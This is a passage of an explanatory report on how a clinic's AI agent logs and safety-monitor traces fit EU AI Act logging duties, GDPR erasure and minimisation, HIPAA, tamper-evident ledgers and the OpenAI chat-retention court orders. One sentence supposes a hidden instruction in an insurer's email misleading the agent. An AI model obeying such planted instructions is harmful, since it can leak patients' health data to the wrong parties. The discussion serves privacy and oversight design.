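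## What does the law require to be recorded, and what does it require to be left out or deleted?

Statistics rarely reveal a single bad run, so a clinic needs some records of individual runs to find one. In the European Union, the AI Act requires logs for certain AI systems, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what an organisation may record about people and how long it may keep those records. The conflict between the two laws is limited, mainly because the AI Act requires records of events but rarely specifies how much content they must contain.

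### Which duties already apply?

The AI Act's logging duties cover only systems it classes as high-risk. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets new dates of 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The National Law Review gives employment and credit assessment as examples of the fields, and medical devices as an example of the products. A type of system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until someone significantly changes its design.

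Many office agents will never be high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act has no separate category for agents, so the classification depends on what an agent does and whose rights it affects. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, and so is a customer service agent that takes part in credit or insurance decisions. The clinic's agent only tells an insurer when an operation took place, so it is probably not high-risk, but nobody can be sure because the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents as of early 2026.

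The GDPR already applies to every trace that contains a patient's data. The AI Act's logging duty will not apply until at least December 2027, so the clinic cannot yet use it to justify keeping traces. It needs another legal basis, such as its legitimate interest in security, and must also meet one of the GDPR's special conditions for using health data.

### Events and content

| Rule | Requirement | At the clinic |
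|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | A high-risk system can automatically record relevant events | The agent opened a chart and emailed an insurer |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | A clerk can stop an email |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | The system's maker and the organisation using it keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless data protection law provides otherwise | The record of the email survives until a complaint arrives |
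| GDPR, Article 5 | Data serves a stated purpose, is limited to what that purpose needs, and goes when the purpose ends | Safety traces do not become training data |
| GDPR, Article 17 | The organisation erases data on request if certain grounds apply | Maria Lopez can ask for old traces to go |
| GDPR, Article 25 | Systems protect data by design and by default | Redaction is on from the start |
| GDPR, Article 35 | The organisation assesses the risks in advance if they are likely to be high | The clinic examines the monitor before switching it on |

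*Article 12*, from the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, lists three purposes for the recorded events: identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, helping the maker monitor it after sale, and helping the organisation using it monitor its operation. It specifies particular data only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where logs must include the input that led to a match. Lawmakers required input data only for this kind of system, which is a good reason to think that an event log without full content can be enough for other high-risk systems.

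The clinic still has to decide what to put in each entry. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* says the Act gives no specific guidance on this, and the European standards that should fill the gap were still drafts in early 2026. An entry for the wrong-chart case might record the time, the rule that applied, and the fact that the agent attached Patient_2's chart to a reply about Patient_1. That would identify the risk without revealing a diagnosis. But if a hidden instruction in an insurer's email had misled the agent, a regulator could reasonably find the entry inadequate because it omits that instruction.

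The Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee a system well enough to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Protection of personal data is itself a fundamental right in the EU, so a clinic could not easily argue that oversight requires letting every supervisor read every chart.

Under the Act, a "provider" is anyone who develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A clinic that commissions its own agent may therefore be both the provider and the user, even if another company runs the model. The clinic would then have both sets of logging duties.

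### When each law defers to the other

Suppose the clinic's agent is high-risk, and Maria Lopez asks the clinic to erase her data two months after a run. The GDPR allows the clinic to refuse if it needs the data to meet a legal obligation. But the six-month rule in the European Commission's *Article 26* applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, and the Future of Life Institute's text of Article 19 contains the same exception. If both laws are read literally, the answer under each depends on the other.

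The law is probably best read as letting the clinic keep whatever the log needs for six months, but nothing more. If a record of events is enough, the clinic has no reason under the AI Act to keep Maria's chart. An organisation that puts whole traces in its official log will find it much harder to limit what it keeps, because it then has to keep them all for six months.

The GDPR also requires some records. If the agent sends Marta Lopez's chart to the wrong insurer, the clinic normally has 72 hours after discovering the breach to notify the data protection authority. It must also tell Marta if the breach is likely to put her at high risk. If the clinic had irreversibly removed all names from its records, it might not know whose chart had leaked. It should therefore store the link between placeholders and patients separately, with stricter access, instead of destroying it after each run.

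The impact assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR is a good place to settle these questions. In it, the clinic has to describe what it will do with the data, show that this is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and its safeguards. The GDPR specifically requires an assessment for large-scale use of health data, so the hospital group would need one, though a single doctor's practice might not.

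### Patients' rights over traces

Maria can ask for a copy of the data the clinic holds about her, including any in traces. The clinic can't simply send her a whole trace, because it may also contain data about the two namesakes. Her mother's cancer is even harder to handle, because it is part of both Maria's medical history and her mother's. The clinic would have to remove what would harm other people's rights and give Maria the rest.

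The clinic first has to find Maria's traces. If every run uses new placeholders and the clinic has deleted the key that links them to patients, a search for Maria will find nothing. The GDPR doesn't require an organisation to keep data that identifies people just to answer requests like hers. Maria could still help the clinic find her traces by supplying the date of the insurer's email.

She can also ask the clinic to correct wrong data. Suppose her chart wrongly listed depression, and the agent repeated it to an insurer. The clinic must correct the chart, but changing the trace would hide what the agent read and sent, so attaching a note to the trace would usually be better. A note may not always be enough, since Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* reports that regulators think correcting data on a permanent ledger may sometimes require erasing the original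 entry.

### Erasing data from a log that nobody can change

The clinic's tamper-evident log makes erasure difficult by design. The most detailed official advice on this is in the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The log resembles a ledger that one organisation runs for itself, which parts of the guidelines do not cover. But the board says that such an organisation should still check whether it needs the ledger, and that the same safeguards could be useful. It also rejects technical impossibility as an excuse. An organisation that has not planned for deletion may have to delete the whole chain.

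The board prefers to keep personal data outside the ledger and store in the ledger only something that can later prove what the data was. It discusses three ways to do this or to protect data inside the ledger.

- *Encryption.* The clinic encrypts the data in the log and later destroys the key. The encrypted data remains personal data, and somebody may eventually break the encryption if the log lasts long enough.
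- *A salted or keyed digest.* The clinic stores the email elsewhere and puts only its digest in the log. After the clinic deletes the email and the salt, nobody should be able to link the digest to Maria, provided the salt was long, random and never leaked.
- *A cryptographic commitment.* This also proves what the data was, but a "perfectly hiding" one reveals nothing about it, however much computing power an attacker has.

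A common commitment of the third kind is

*C* = *g*^*m* × *h*^*r*

where *m* is a number that represents the email, *r* is a random number, and *g* and *h* are fixed public values in a system where numbers wrap around after a very large prime. For every other possible email, there is some value of *r* that gives the same *C*. Once the clinic has deleted *m* and *r*, even a correct guess is impossible to confirm. The drawback is that somebody with a powerful enough computer, such as a large quantum computer, could find a false email that also fits *C*.

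The EDPB says a digest is personal data, even with a salt, while the original data and the salt still exist. It is less clear whether a digest is personal data for a company that receives nothing else. In *EDPS v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that data with the names replaced is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who cannot reasonably identify anyone. Slaughter and May's lawyers criticise the EDPB for not explaining when a digest would meet that test. The clinic should treat its digests as personal data because it holds the means to link them to patients.

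Erasure also affects how the clinic should generate its salts. Deriving them all from one secret key is convenient, but then the clinic cannot erase only Maria's entries, because it could recalculate her salts until it destroyed the key, and destroying the key would lose the proof for every patient. The clinic could instead create one key per patient per month, and destroy each month's keys when the retention period ended, or Maria's keys earlier if she made a valid request. An email about two patients would need a separate digest for each patient's data, so that erasing one patient's data did not destroy the proof for the other.

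Destroying the key is not enough if copies survive in backups or with an independent party that holds the salts for auditors. The time and recipient in the entry could still identify Maria. The clinic should therefore keep exact times and recipients in an ordinary database that it can delete, and put only their digests in the permanent log.

### Staff whose agents are monitored

A trace records what a clerk asked the agent to do, when, and how often the clerk corrected it. The clerk has the same GDPR rights as Maria, including the right to know about the monitoring and to request a copy of the data. Consent is rarely a valid basis for monitoring employees, because they can't easily refuse their employer.

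In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had dismissed an engineer after reading his private messages on a work account. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy because its courts had not properly examined matters such as whether he had advance warning, how much the employer read and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. A monitor that reports only "wrong recipient" is easier to defend under this test than one that gives managers the clerk's conversations with the agent.

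National law may add protection. In Germany, for example, a works council has a right of co-determination over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

The AI Act treats AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk. If the hospital group used its safety monitor to rank clerks, the monitor could become a high-risk system even if the agent it monitors is not. Article 26 would then require the hospital to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using it. The hospital also monitors its reviewers when it logs who opened which trace. It should use that log to detect snooping, not to measure how fast the reviewers work.

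### Health privacy in the United States

Most American clinics and health insurers must follow the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), whose "minimum necessary" rule resembles data minimisation. The rule applies when a clinic answers an insurer about payment or has somebody check the quality of its work, though not when one doctor sends a chart to another for treatment. A clinic that sends traces to a monitoring company for a quality check should therefore leave out what the check doesn't need.

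HIPAA's security rule requires clinics to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. Like Article 12, it doesn't require logs to include full content. Clinics must keep certain documents, such as their security policies, for six years, but this requirement doesn't clearly cover every system log.

The monitoring company must normally sign a contract that makes it directly responsible for protecting the data. According to guidance from the US health department, even a cloud company that stores only encrypted records and has no key must sign one. Sealed hardware and customer-held keys may reduce the risk to patients, but they probably do not remove the need for this contract.

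These rules do not apply to redacted traces that count as de-identified. The simplest way to qualify is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names and any date related to the patient that is more precise than a year, such as the operation date. Labels that the clinic calculates from patients' names do not qualify, even if the calculation uses a secret key, which rules out the method in Xia and Park's SlotGuard. Random labels could qualify. A clinic that needs dates can instead have an expert certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small.

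HIPAA gives patients no general right to have their data deleted. They can ask for copies and corrections, but mainly of records that the clinic uses to make decisions about them, and those records may not include a monitor's traces.

### A court order to keep deleted conversations

The *New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had written. On 13 May 2025, Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output that it would otherwise have deleted. Willison writes in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered temporary chats and output generated for paying customers' own software, which OpenAI normally kept for 30 days. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers with zero data retention.

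OpenAI's attempts to overturn the order failed. *OpenAI must continue retaining ChatGPT conversation logs, US judge affirms* (Rubenfeld and Whitford, 2025) reported that a second judge, Sidney Stein, upheld it in June. The parties then negotiated an end to the general duty to retain conversations, and Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* dates its end to 26 September 2025. *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (Willison, 2025) noted that the conversations already saved remained accessible and that OpenAI also had to keep data from accounts that the *Times* had flagged.

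The publishers also wanted to read ordinary stored conversations. They first sought 120 million, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025). OpenAI later objected that 99.99% of the sample, all but about 2,000 conversations, had nothing to do with the case. It proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, but the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein upheld the order to produce the whole sample.

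The court required some protection. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, OpenAI had to remove personal details, a strict confidentiality order applied, and the sample left out temporary, deleted and business chats. It was unclear how well the personal details had been removed. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs in March 2026.

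The 20 million conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order. OpenAI still had them because it had kept them in the normal course of business. The larger known disclosure thus came from ordinary storage, although the unusual order to stop deleting attracted much of the alarm. A short retention period therefore protects a clinic against later lawsuits, though a court can suspend it.

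Deleting records can also cause legal trouble. In a July 2026 motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had made billions of conversations unsearchable by deleting or compressing them. These are one side's allegations, not findings. The clinic should still be able to stop deletion of particular traces when it expects a lawsuit, without stopping it for everyone.

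### Do investigators need more than the law requires?

Researchers who study AI failures want fuller records than an event log. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) recommends recording a system's inputs and outputs, model version, settings and other technical details so that investigators can reconstruct what led to an incident. It also recommends tamper-evident storage and restricted access.

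The best evidence they cite is a study by Yan and colleagues (2025), which found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. If the clinic deletes every trace that its monitor clears, it will have no trace to examine when a patient complains about something the monitor missed. The share of incidents reported by people may be quite different for office agents, since many faults in a cloud service have little to do with an agent's misbehaviour.

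Sidhu and colleagues also recommend collecting only strictly necessary data and avoiding health data unless it is essential. This conflicts with recording inputs and outputs at the clinic, where almost every input contains health data. They acknowledge that minimisation can leave too little detail to trace an incident, and they let each organisation decide how to balance the two.

Some of the records they want expose almost no private data. A list of model updates and changes to the agent's permissions and safeguards contains no patient data, but it may explain why the agent suddenly started attaching charts. Their proposed incident report covers what the system did, which version was running, how many people it affected and what kind of harm they suffered. The clinic could report all of this without sending anyone a transcript, although it might have to read the trace first.

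The remaining question is how long to keep full traces in case somebody complains. As a made-up example, suppose half of all complaints arrive within 14 days, half of the rest within the next 14, and so on.

| Full traces kept for | Complaints that arrive in time | Traces stored by the hospital group |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 29% | 0.7 million |
| 30 days | 77% | 3 million |
| 60 days | 95% | 6 million |
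| 180 days | Over 99.9% | 18 million |

Extending retention from 30 to 60 days would preserve the evidence for many more complaints, while extending it from 60 to 180 would triple the amount of stored data to cover the last 5% of complaints. Real complaints may arrive much later, especially if patients learn of a leak only when an insurer raises their premium. The hospital group could measure the delay from the dates of past complaints, without opening any traces, and use the result to justify its retention period in the impact assessment.
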